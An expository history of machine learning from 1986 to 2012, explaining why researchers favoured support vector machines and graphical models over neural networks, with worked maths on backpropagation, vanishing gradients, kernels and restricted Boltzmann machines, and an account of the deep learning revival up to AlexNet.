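# Neural networks out of favour: the support vector machine era, 1995 to 2012

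## Why researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, 1986 to 1998

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. One of its oldest tools is the neural network, a model made of layers of simple units whose connection weights are learned from data. Neural networks attracted wide interest after 1986, lost most of it in the 1990s and became the field's main method after 2012. From roughly 1995 to 2012, most machine learning researchers preferred other tools, chiefly the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and the graphical model, a network of variables whose links represent probabilistic dependencies. In *Machine Learning*, a lecture on the history of the field, Mitchell (2026) recalled that by 2012 only "a smallish number of researchers" still worked on neural networks.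 Much of the case for the switch was technical, and it was a good one given the evidence available in 1995.

### Layered networks and backpropagation

A unit in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a function to the sum. In the 1980s the usual function was the logistic sigmoid, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. To recognise a handwritten digit, for instance, the network takes in the brightness of each pixel and has ten output units, one per digit. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

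Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known early neural network, had hidden units, but he had no way to train them. Cortes and Vapnik recount in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995) that nobody in Rosenblatt's time knew how to adjust all the weights at once, so he fixed the earlier ones and trained only those of the output unit. Work on perceptrons largely stopped after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single trainable layer cannot compute even "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

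Backpropagation removed the restriction. The program runs an example forward through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then goes on to the next example. Several people found the method independently, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

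Neural networks appealed to researchers because their hidden layers could learn useful features from examples. Hinton told Mitchell about a network that learned facts from family trees and had to name a relative when given a person and a relationship. It learned a list of features for each person, without being given what the people had in common, because those features improved its predictions. Hinton had 112 examples and kept eight for testing, a very small test of such a broad idea. In later, more practical work, Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network on about five minutes of human driving to steer a vehicle from camera images. He later let it drive most of the roughly 100 miles from Pittsburgh to Erie. Yann LeCun, then in Hinton's group in Toronto, began work on convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position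 of an image.

### Where training failed

The trouble with neural networks was training them. Training is like walking downhill in a landscape where height is the error and each weight is a direction. If the landscape is convex, like a bowl, walking downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's landscape is not convex. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, does not change what the network computes, so every good solution has many copies elsewhere in the landscape. If the landscape were convex, a network halfway between two such copies would be at least as good as they are. Instead, it has two identical units where it needed two different ones, and is usually worse. There are ridges between the copies, and there may also be poor valleys and long flat stretches.

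The result of training therefore depended on its starting point and on settings that researchers had to choose by trial, including the number of layers and units, the size of the initial weights and the size of the step taken after each example. Sepp Hochreiter's 1998 paper *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* reports that the same 36-weight network learned a small memory task in 78 per cent of runs with a step size of 1, 56 per cent with a step size of 4 and 22 per cent with a step size of 10. The network had feedback, which made it harder to train than most, but the figures give a fair idea of why newcomers found the method exasperating.

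*Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes earlier studies in which deep networks generally did no better, and often did worse, than networks with one or two hidden layers. Researchers at the time usually attributed this to training getting stuck in poor local minima or on plateaus of the error surface. There was also a more specific cause, which can be derived mathematically.

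Backpropagation carries an error signal from the output towards the input. At each layer, it multiplies the signal by the weight of the connection and by the slope of the unit's curve. For a sigmoid unit with output y, the slope is y(1 − y), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at y = 0.5. With weights of size 1, at most a quarter of the signal remains after one layer, 1/1,024 after five, and less than a millionth after ten. As a result, the early layers stay close to their random starting values while the last layers learn, a problem researchers call the vanishing gradient.

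In a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) studied the problem in recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs and so can handle sequences. A recurrent network that runs for twenty steps amounts to a network of about twenty layers that share weights, so the same multiplication applies. In the 1998 paper, Hochreiter showed that the signal along any one path shrinks at every step if the weights are below 4. Larger weights don't help, because they push the unit towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. A larger step size doesn't help either, because it enlarges the changes to early and late layers by the same factor. However, the signal travels back along many paths at once, and their sum can offset some of the loss. Hochreiter could therefore guarantee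 exponential decay of the whole signal only if every weight in a network of n units was below 4/n.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found that a recurrent network can store information robustly or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both. They asked a single unit connected to itself to remember one bit, set by the first few inputs, despite noise in the later inputs. To hold the bit, the unit must settle into a state from which small disturbances cannot dislodge it. Because a gradient measures the effect of small disturbances, the stability that protects the memory also wipes out the signal that training needs. In their experiments, training on sequences of only 20 steps seldom succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight small, and it succeeded even less often on longer sequences.

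Vanishing gradients probably drove away fewer researchers than their later fame suggests. Most networks of the period had a single hidden layer, so the error signal hardly faded. The problem did block the obvious way to improve networks, which was to make them deeper. By 1997 recurrent networks had a remedy in the "long short-term memory", whose special units pass the error back undiminished. It learned to bridge gaps of 1,000 steps, but it did not bring the field back to neural networks.

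### The widest margin

The support vector machine, the main rival to neural networks, came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which also employed several leading neural network researchers in the early 1990s. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik, by now at Bell Labs, had devised a way to separate two classes by the widest possible gap. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon recalls sharing an office with Vapnik and having heated discussions about the method. By her account, her husband, Bernhard Boser, programmed it in the three months before the couple left for California. When Vapnik proposed extending it with products of the inputs, she suggested a shortcut from another Soviet method of the 1960s, which he resisted at first because its inventors had belonged to a competing team. The resulting paper, *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*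 (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992), credits both Soviet sources, which supports the outline of her account but doesn't confirm the disagreement.

Each training example is a list of numbers x with a label y that is +1 or −1. A linear classifier uses weights w and a constant b, chosen so that w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. (The dot product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.) The boundary between the classes is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface where w·x + b = 0. If one boundary separates the classes, countless others do too. Vapnik chose the one that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

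To turn this into a calculation, scale w and b so that the nearest examples have w·x + b equal to exactly +1 or −1. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the classes is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The widest gap thus belongs to the shortest w, and the task becomes:

minimise ½ w·w, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Only the examples on the edge of the gap, called support vectors, affect the boundary. Deleting all the others would give the same boundary.

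Real data rarely separate so cleanly, and the 1992 method had no proper answer when they did not. Cortes and Vapnik supplied one, the soft margin. They gave each example an allowance ξᵢ, which is zero if the example lies on the correct side of the gap, and grows as it strays into the gap or across the boundary. In the form that later became standard, the task is:

minimise ½ w·w + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

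The constant C sets how heavily violations are penalised. A large C forces the boundary to fit nearly every example, while a small one allows some errors in return for a wider gap. The penalty is based on the total size of the errors rather than their number, which keeps the problem easy to solve. Cortes and Vapnik pointed out that minimising the number of errors is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the data grow.

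Training a support vector machine is easy because the optimization problem is convex. The term w·w is a convex quadratic, and both the sum of the allowances and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also a global one. Boser and colleagues considered this an important advantage over methods whose results depend on initial conditions or on settings that are hard to control, a description that fits neural networks. Neural network researchers agreed about the mathematics. LeCun, Bengio and colleagues drew the same contrast between a non-convex objective and a quadratic one with linear constraints in *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an undated abstract that Cortes and Vapnik also signed. They added that both methods had handled hundreds of thousands of examples.

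### Kernels

The boundary described so far is flat, and a flat boundary fails on most interesting problems. The old remedy was to compute extra features, such as all products of pairs of inputs, and draw a flat boundary among those, but the number of features soon becomes unmanageable. Guyon proposed a shortcut that avoids computing them. In the solution to the margin problem, w is a weighted sum of support vectors, so the classifier uses the examples only in dot products. If an easily computed function K(x, z) equals the dot product of the features of x and z, the program can use that function, called a kernel, instead.

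For example, let x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), and let the kernel K be the square of the dot product. Then x·z = 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, so K(x, z) = 25. Mapping each vector to the features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) gives (1, 2√2, 4) for x and (9, 3√2, 1) for z. The dot product of these feature vectors is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25, the same value the kernel gave without computing the features.

With two inputs the saving is trivial. With the 256 pixels of a small image and a polynomial of degree 7 there are about 10¹⁶ features, and the kernel still costs 256 multiplications and one power. Cortes and Vapnik tried this on 7,300 handwritten digits from US mail, with 2,000 more for testing:

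| Degree of polynomial | Test error | Support vectors per classifier | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about 10⁹ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about 10¹⁶ |

The error hardly changed even in the bottom row, where the model had vastly more adjustable numbers than examples. By the usual reasoning of statistics, such a model can fit any data and normally predicts new examples badly. The SVM was a general method with hardly any tuning, yet its error was also lower than the 5.1 per cent of LeNet1, a convolutional network that LeCun's group had designed for digits, and it trained faster. The comparison was not quite even, because Cortes and Vapnik straightened and smoothed the images first and took LeNet1's figure from an earlier publication.

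Vapnik's theory offered an explanation. Suppose one example is removed from the training set, and the classifier is retrained and then tested on that example. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the classifier still gets it right, so only support vectors can produce errors. The expected error on new data is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of features does not appear in this bound. A more general bound adds the error on the training data to a penalty for the classifier's capacity, roughly the number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. A wide margin keeps the capacity low however many features there are.

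Neural networks had no theorems as tidy as these, but the theorems guaranteed less than enthusiasts sometimes thought. The bounds were loose. One of the classifiers that Cortes and Vapnik trained on 60,000 digits had 2,765 support vectors, which put the bound on its error at 4.6 per cent, but its actual error on 10,000 test digits was 0.63 per cent. Boser and colleagues stated that the widest margin does not guarantee the best performance on new data. The theory also does not determine which kernel to use. In the table, the error falls by more than half between degree 1 and degree 2, a difference found by trying both. Convexity ensures that the program finds the best boundary for the given features, even if those features are poor.

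### Graphical models

An SVM makes one prediction about one input, and graphical models suited the many problems that don't fit that form. Mitchell gives the example of a network with variables for whether a patient smokes, has lung cancer and has an abnormal X-ray. Links join the variables that directly influence each other, and the network represents the probability of every combination. A doctor can enter whatever is known and get probabilities for the rest, whether they are causes or effects. The links also greatly reduce how many numbers must be estimated. For 20 yes-or-no variables in a chain, each depending only on the one before, 39 numbers are enough, while an unrestricted table would need over a million. Daphne Koller, who designed many of the learning algorithms, told Mitchell that real applications went beyond a list of inputs and a single output. A picture may hold a dog, a Frisbee,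 a beach and three children building a sandcastle, and Koller wanted a model of how they relate to one another. Michael Jordan, another leader of the movement, remembered it as a meeting of two communities that had been "way too separate", since statisticians had long worried about bias and calibration and machine learning researchers had not. Both were speaking decades later. The drawback was that a person usually had to decide what the variables were and how they were linked, which Bengio and LeCun counted against the approach.

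### What kernels could not do cheaply

Their main target, though, was the SVM. The kernel determines its features, and training adjusts a single layer of weights on top of them, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron. Cortes and Vapnik had quoted with some pride a remark that their digit classifier would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The remark was true, but it also meant that the classifier made no use of the relationship between neighbouring pixels.

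Bengio and LeCun concentrated on local kernels, especially the popular Gaussian kernel, whose value is near 1 when two examples are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. An SVM with such a kernel stores examples as templates and classifies a new input by its resemblance to them. This works if similar inputs nearly always have the same label, but similar images often have different labels. A U and an O drawn in the same place share more pixels than two copies of the same U a few pixels apart, so the classifier needs separate templates for the shifted U. The number of templates also multiplies when parts of an image vary independently. If two small shapes can each appear in any of 1,000 positions, matching whole images requires a million templates, one for each pair of positions, while a network with local feature detectors needs 2,000 detectors, one for each shape in each position.

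In the mathematical version of the argument, if a straight line through the space of inputs must cross the boundary between the classes 2k times, a classifier with a Gaussian kernel needs at least k support vectors, and hence at least k training examples. The paper's illustration uses a wave-shaped boundary that a line crosses 19 times. This takes at least 10 Gaussians, although a sine function describes the wave with a handful of numbers. An extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. For 20 bits, the classifier needs at least 524,288 Gaussians if they are centred on examples, but 21 are enough if training can also move the centres. The SVM needs so many Gaussians here more because its first layer cannot learn than because it has few layers.

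Bengio and LeCun conceded that parity is a toy problem, and that the result on crossings concerns exact boundaries when a rough one may be enough. They also granted that a kernel designed for the task can get round the problem, though designing one takes human labour, and that the difficulty depends on how much the answer varies, not on the number of inputs as such. A more awkward objection is that an efficient representation is of little use if nobody can train it. Convolutional networks with five to seven layers did train well, though Bengio and LeCun had no definitive explanation for this, but most other deep networks did not. Most researchers in 1998 reasonably chose a method that reliably found the best answer among fixed features over one that might in principle find much better features but in practice often got stuck.

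The other limit was the size of the training set. Training an SVM involves the kernel value of every pair of examples, so the full table grows with the square of the number of examples. For 60,000 examples it has 3.6 billion entries, about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes each, far more than a 1990s workstation could hold. Boser and colleagues avoided building the full table by training on one portion of the data, keeping the support vectors, adding the examples from the next portion that violated the margin, and repeating this until they had covered all the data. The table for 2,765 support vectors has only 7.6 million entries. This method works as long as there are few support vectors, but data with many variations produces many, and each one adds a kernel calculation to every later prediction. In a neural network, learning from one more example takes the same amount of computation however many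 came before.

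## How the field treated neural networks, and who kept working on them

The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) took its name from neural networks, yet by the end of the 1990s neural networks had become a handicap there. In 2000 its organisers pointed out that the words "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks (a type of graphical model) and variational methods (ways of approximating probabilities that are too hard to compute exactly) correlated positively. The source for this is *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a paper by three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), which does not report how strong the correlations were. The correlations also cannot show whether reviewers were prejudiced or the papers were weak.

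People who worked on neural networks had no doubt that the field was prejudiced against their work. Yoshua Bengio said he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on the subject, according to KDnuggets' *Talking Machine*, a summary of podcast interviews from 2014. The students feared that conferences would reject their papers, which "did happen quite a bit". LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks had become a "topic of mockery". A French computer vision researcher recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory, somebody had to volunteer to have lunch with him because nobody wanted to go. That story comes from one of three anonymous interviews in *La revanche des neurones*, a social history of artificial intelligence by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018).

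### A fall within one field

Neural networks became clearly dominant in the wider scientific literature in the mid-1990s, just when machine learning researchers were giving them up. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database that covers all the sciences, for terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "artificial neural network". They found 106,278 publications, against 65,522 on symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and logic. They judged dominance by comparing how many publications from each group other researchers cited in each period.

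Both can be true, because symbolic AI was collapsing at the time and neural networks could overtake it without growing much. The search would also have included engineers and chemists who applied neural networks to their own problems. The comparison doesn't cover SVMs, which belong to neither group of search terms. Cardon and colleagues' map of authors who are cited together even places Vapnik on the same side as LeCun and Hinton. The evidence fits a loss of standing among machine learning specialists much better than a general abandonment.

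Industry also kept using neural networks. From the mid-1990s, banks used a cheque reader that LeCun's group had designed at Bell Labs. The digits of a handwritten amount often touch, so it is not clear in advance where one ends and the next begins. The cheque reader tried many ways of dividing the amount, scored each piece with a convolutional network, and chose the sequence with the best total. LeCun, Bengio, Léon Bottou and Patrick Haffner worked out how to train the whole system from the correct amount alone, without anyone marking the position of each digit. In 2010, Google used convolutional networks to blur faces and number plates in Street View, according to *It’s only impossible until it’s not*, a timeline by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

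### The results on handwritten digits

If SVMs had simply produced better results, there would be little left to explain. Handwritten digits offer the best test, because both camps worked on them for years, at first in the same building. Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues (1995), in *Learning Algorithms For Classification*, compared methods for reading digits in a paper that Vapnik, Cortes and Guyon also signed. By 2003 the usual benchmark was MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Simard and colleagues set their own results beside earlier ones:

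| Method | Distorted copies used in training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network (2003) | none | 1.6% |
| SVM | simple | 1.4% |
| Two-layer network (2003) | simple | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network (1998) | simple | 0.8% |
| Two-layer network (2003) | elastic | 0.7% |
| Virtual SVM | simple | 0.6% |
| Simple convolutional network (2003) | simple | 0.6% |
| Simple convolutional network (2003) | elastic | 0.4% |

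The middle column matters as much as the first. A seven is still a seven when it is shifted or tilted a little, so a researcher can make extra training examples by distorting existing ones. The simple distortions shift, rotate or skew the whole image. For the elastic ones, Simard and colleagues gave every pixel a random displacement, smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and scaled them up. This imitates the small, uncontrolled movements of the muscles in a writer's hand. Training on elastic copies cut the error of the plain two-layer network from 1.6 to 0.7 per cent, with no change to the network's design.

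With simple distortions, the best SVM and the best convolutional network tied at 0.6 per cent, or about 60 mistakes in 10,000 digits. That SVM was a "virtual" one, meaning that its training set included distorted copies of its support vectors. This makes the label on the ordinary SVM doubtful. If the ordinary SVM had no distorted copies, it should be compared with the two-layer network, at 1.6 per cent, which it slightly beat. The convolutional network set the record with elastic distortions, but the table has no SVM trained on those, so some of its lead may be due to the training data.

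Convolutional networks slightly outperformed SVMs on digits, so LeCun had good reason to feel that the field was ignoring a method that worked. But their advantage came from a design that suits images. Simard and colleagues judged that ordinary neural networks did about as well as other methods that take no account of how the inputs are arranged. A researcher with a few hundred patient records had no reason to prefer neural networks. Hinton concedes more than LeCun does, saying in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* that in the 1990s other methods "work better" on data sets of modest size. Cardon and colleagues also describe SVMs as performing very well on small data sets.

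### Theory or convenience

LeCun has long attributed the switch to a preference for methods that come with proofs. He made the case most sharply in 2017, after Ali Rahimi, accepting the Test of Time award at NIPS, compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on many methods, especially in deep learning, without understanding them. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that Rahimi's attitude was the same one that had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, "despite ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations". He argued that researchers had moved to convex methods because those were guaranteed to converge and neural network training was not. He likened them to a man who searches for his car keys under a street light although he knows he lost them elsewhere. He added that inventions have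 almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

Theory had unusual prestige in the 1990s. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that supporters of SVMs met paper after paper with the same objection, "it's not convex", and dismissed the results as a knack. He was on the losing side. Thomas Dietterich, a former executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, was not, and he told Mitchell that SVMs were probably the only case in the field's history in which theory led and practice followed. A few minutes later he thought of another, boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

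Dietterich's recollections also count against LeCun's account, though, because he describes a field that was paying more attention to experiments. In the 1980s, he said, researchers often did not test their programs on separate data. By 2000 they did, and they also ran statistical tests on the differences between methods. Boosting won people over when its inventors tried it on 26 data sets and it beat a single decision tree on all of them. Researchers who changed their minds on evidence like that can hardly have been indifferent to results. Dietterich remembers the years around 2000 as a peak of progress and excitement about methods other than neural networks.

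Convenience probably explains more of the switch than theory does. Anyone could solve an SVM problem with an existing quadratic optimization program, and according to Dietterich, computer scientists had written much faster programs for SVMs within about a year. Using neural networks took skills that few people had. The vision researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues said that only five laboratories in the world could make them work, and that his own could not.

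Part of the difficulty was programming. In a convolutional network, units near the edge of an image have fewer connections than those in the middle, which complicates backpropagation. Simard and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that each unit passes its share of the error to a fixed number of units below it. Bugs are also hard to notice, because a network with a bug often still learns, only less well than it should. To catch them, Simard and colleagues suggested changing each input and weight very slightly, measuring the effect on the output, and checking that it agrees with what backpropagation computes. Their network needed none of the special tricks of the 1990s, and they hoped to dispel the belief that training took "arcane black magic". By 2003, however, most of the field had already stopped working on neural networks.

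The two explanations overlap more than LeCun allows. Convexity appealed to mathematicians, but it also meant that two people who trained the same SVM on the same data would get the same classifier, which made it much easier to check a colleague's result or build on it. Neural networks had to be clearly better to outweigh this advantage, and outside a few tasks they were not. The same vision researcher remembered LeCun announcing a ten-layer network that did as well as the alternatives. When his colleagues asked what was new about it, LeCun answered that there was not enough data, which turned out to be right, though at the time he was asking them to take it on trust.

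### The groups that stayed

Even LeCun stopped working on neural networks for about five years, partly because of rejection and partly because AT&T, where he worked, split up in 1996. The engineers who had turned the cheque reader into a product went to Lucent, while LeCun's research group stayed with AT&T. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, LeCun told Mitchell, nobody had any idea what a convolutional network was. He called the outcome "really depressing". Also in 1996, he became head of a department and decided to drop machine learning, where interest had moved elsewhere anyway, and work on DjVu, a way of compressing scanned documents for the internet. The long paper on the cheque reader appeared in 1998, after the project had ended. LeCun returned to neural networks when he left AT&T in 2002, and became a professor at New York University the next year. He opened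 a bottle of champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

Hinton never stopped working on neural networks, but much of his work in these years resembled that of the other camp. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists probabilistic papers on mixture models, belief networks and switching state-space models. The two camps' work overlapped. A 1995 paper presents a training method for "self-organizing neural networks", and a closely related 1999 paper is titled "Variational Learning in Non-linear Gaussian Belief Networks". "Variational" was one of the words that correlated with acceptance at NIPS in 2000. Some of the correlation that the organisers noticed may therefore reflect what researchers chose to call their work. Hinton's standing did not suffer much. He founded a research unit at University College London in 1998, was elected to the Royal Society the same year, and returned to Toronto in 2001.

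Bengio kept working on neural networks in Montreal, and in 2003 he published one that learned to predict the next word of a text. In Switzerland, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group continued to develop its recurrent network, the long short-term memory, with European funding.

A programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) brought Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together. CIFAR had already supported Hinton from 1987 until he left for London. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, the vision researcher David Fleet and others persuaded it to start Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. They proposed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). LeCun joined, as did Andrew Ng, who later co-founded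 Google's deep learning project. In 2005 the programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 selected participants. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, according to its page *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which uses the programme's current name.

LeCun described a more modest purpose to Mitchell. He said the members set out to revive machine learning researchers' interest in neural networks, and it took them about ten years. It is hard to say how much of the revival was due to CIFAR, which has good reason to credit itself generously in its own histories. Cardon and colleagues overstate its role when they call it the group's main and only backer, since Hinton also credits Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. But through CIFAR, a small, scattered group gained regular meetings, a supply of students, and money that did not depend on the approval of reviewers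 who preferred SVMs.

### A refused workshop and a rejected paper

The group also changed the name of its subject. LeCun told Mitchell that they began to speak of "deep learning" because people laughed at "neural networks", and that nobody remembers who thought of the new name. Cardon and colleagues credit Hinton with introducing it in 2006. In 2007 the group proposed a workshop on deep learning for NIPS, and the organisers turned it down. (Cardon and colleagues say that NIPS refused the group's papers.) The group then used money from CIFAR to hold what LeCun calls a "pirate workshop", and took the participants by coach to a hotel in Vancouver.

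LeCun gave a talk there titled "Who is afraid of non-convex functions?" He showed several results where neural networks beat SVMs, and told the audience that the field had an epidemic of "convexitis". He argued that if experiments point to something that theory cannot guarantee, the theory is inadequate. By his account hundreds of people came, which suggests that the organisers had misjudged how interested attendees were. LeCun dates the change in machine learning to about this time. Once enough people took an interest, papers on neural networks began to reach reviewers who knew something about them.

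Computer vision took longer to accept neural networks. In 2011 LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the field's main conference. They had trained a convolutional network to label every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. LeCun says that the network matched or beat the best published results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviewers were strongly against the paper. LeCun told Mitchell that most of them had never heard of convolutional networks and could not believe that an unknown method worked so well. One reviewer asked, in effect, why anyone would learn features that they could design by hand. KDnuggets also reports the objection that nobody could tell what the network had learned, and LeCun's remark that many people in the field had built careers on designing features.

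The story relies on LeCun's own account, and selective conferences reject good papers every year. Still, the objections he recalls were to the kind of method, not the experiments, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper. LeCun wrote to the CVPR programme chair that he would tell his students not to bother submitting there any more. He had been more hopeful at a 2011 workshop at MIT, where he told vision researchers that they would all be learning their features within five years.

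## From deep belief nets to AlexNet, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 Hinton's group in Toronto published a way to train a network with several hidden layers without first sending an error signal back through all of them (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*). They trained the layers one at a time, starting from the pixels and mostly without labels. Their deep belief net could generate images of digits as well as classify them. It was also a graphical model, which made it easier to present to researchers who had given up on neural networks.

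### Training one layer at a time

Graphical models with many hidden units made it hard to infer the hidden causes of an image. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a house that suddenly jumps. An earthquake or a truck hitting the house would explain the jump, but both are rare, so evidence for one makes the other unlikely. The program therefore can't decide about each cause separately, and the number of combinations of causes to consider doubles with every hidden unit.

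The restricted Boltzmann machine avoids this problem. It has one layer of visible units, such as pixels, and one layer of hidden units that act as feature detectors. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every pixel has a connection to every detector, but there are no connections within a layer, so once the pixels are known the program can set each detector independently. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, give the energy of a combination of pixels v and detectors h as:

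E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and detector j, and each b is a constant that makes its unit more or less likely to be on. The probability of a combination is proportional to e⁻ᴱ, so low energy means high probability. Training should lower the energy of real images and raise that of others. An exact calculation would have to cover every combination, and with 784 pixels and 500 detectors there are 2¹²⁸⁴ of them. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, takes four steps:

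1. Set the pixels to a training image, and switch each detector on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ is the logistic sigmoid.
2. Use the detectors to produce a new image, a "confabulation", by switching each pixel on with probability σ(bᵢ + Σ hⱼwᵢⱼ).
3. Set the detectors again, this time from the confabulation.
4. Change each weight by ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon), where ε is the step size and the brackets give the fraction of cases in which pixel and detector are on together, first for real images and then for confabulations.

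If a pixel and a detector are on together for 60 per cent of the real images and 40 per cent of the confabulations, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.02. The rule only approximates the true gradient, which would take many more rounds of steps 2 and 3 to compute, but it works well in practice.

To build the deep belief net, Hinton and colleagues froze the weights of the first machine and used the activity of its 500 detectors as the data for a second machine, also with 500 detectors. A third machine, with 2,000 detectors, received the second machine's activity and the digit labels. The group proved that adding a layer can improve a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the data, but the proof assumes exact learning, so the guarantee does not hold for contrastive divergence, which is approximate.

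In a final stage, the program adjusted the layers to one another. On an upward pass, it set the hidden units from an image and changed the downward weights so that each layer better reproduced the one below. On a downward pass, it generated an image from the top and changed the upward weights so that they better recovered the hidden states that had produced the image. This stage reduced the error on the MNIST test digits from 2.49 to 1.25 per cent. The whole training took about a week.

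The paper compares this with 1.4 per cent for an SVM and about 1.5 per cent for the best ordinary networks trained by backpropagation. The deep belief net misclassified about 15 fewer digits in 10,000 than the SVM. None of these methods used distorted copies or any knowledge of which pixels are neighbours. (Simard and colleagues had listed the same SVM figure as a result with distortions, apparently by mistake.) The paper also reports that both SVMs and convolutional networks had already done far better with distorted copies. The deep belief net showed that a deep network could be trained to a competitive error rate, but people who wanted the lowest error had no reason to switch to it.

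### What pre-training was worth

Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov soon combined the method with backpropagation. They trained a stack of Boltzmann machines on unlabelled images, then started backpropagation through the whole network from the resulting weights. This gave an error rate of 1.2 per cent on MNIST, compared with 1.6 per cent for the best result they cited from random starting weights.

Their more striking experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. This one compressed drawings of curves from 784 pixels to six numbers through five hidden layers, then reconstructed them through five more. With pre-training, the reconstructions were almost perfect, but without it the network produced the average of all the training images for every input, even after prolonged training.

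Bengio's group in Montreal showed that the Boltzmann machine was not essential. They trained each layer as a small autoencoder to reconstruct the output of the layer below, and this gave backpropagation a good starting point too.

Researchers were less sure why pre-training helped. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argued that it helped because a label carries much less information than an image. A choice among ten digits is worth at most 3.3 bits, so a network with over a million weights can easily fit the labels by accident. In 2010, Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and others compared networks with the same error on the training data and found that the pre-trained ones made fewer errors on new data. Pre-training also made small networks worse, which suggests that it worked partly by restricting the weights and not only by fixing vanishing gradients.

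The same year, Xavier Glorot and Bengio traced part of the training problem to the initial weights. If a unit adds up n inputs, each with variance V and multiplied by a random weight with variance s, the sum has variance nsV. Researchers commonly drew the weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes s equal to 1/(3n). The variance therefore falls to a third at each layer, and to 1/243 after five layers, even before the unit's curve reduces it further. The error signal shrinks in the same way as it travels back through the layers. Glorot and Bengio instead set s to 2/(n + m), where m is the number of units in the next layer. If the layers are equally wide, ns is 1, and the signal keeps its size in both directions as long as the units stay on the steep part of their curve.

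Another remedy was to replace the sigmoid with a rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x). Its slope, unlike a sigmoid's, stays at 1 for any positive input. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tested rectified units on a four-layer convolutional network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their 2012 paper on the network now called AlexNet. The four-layer network reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster with rectified units than with tanh units, which are closely related to the sigmoid.

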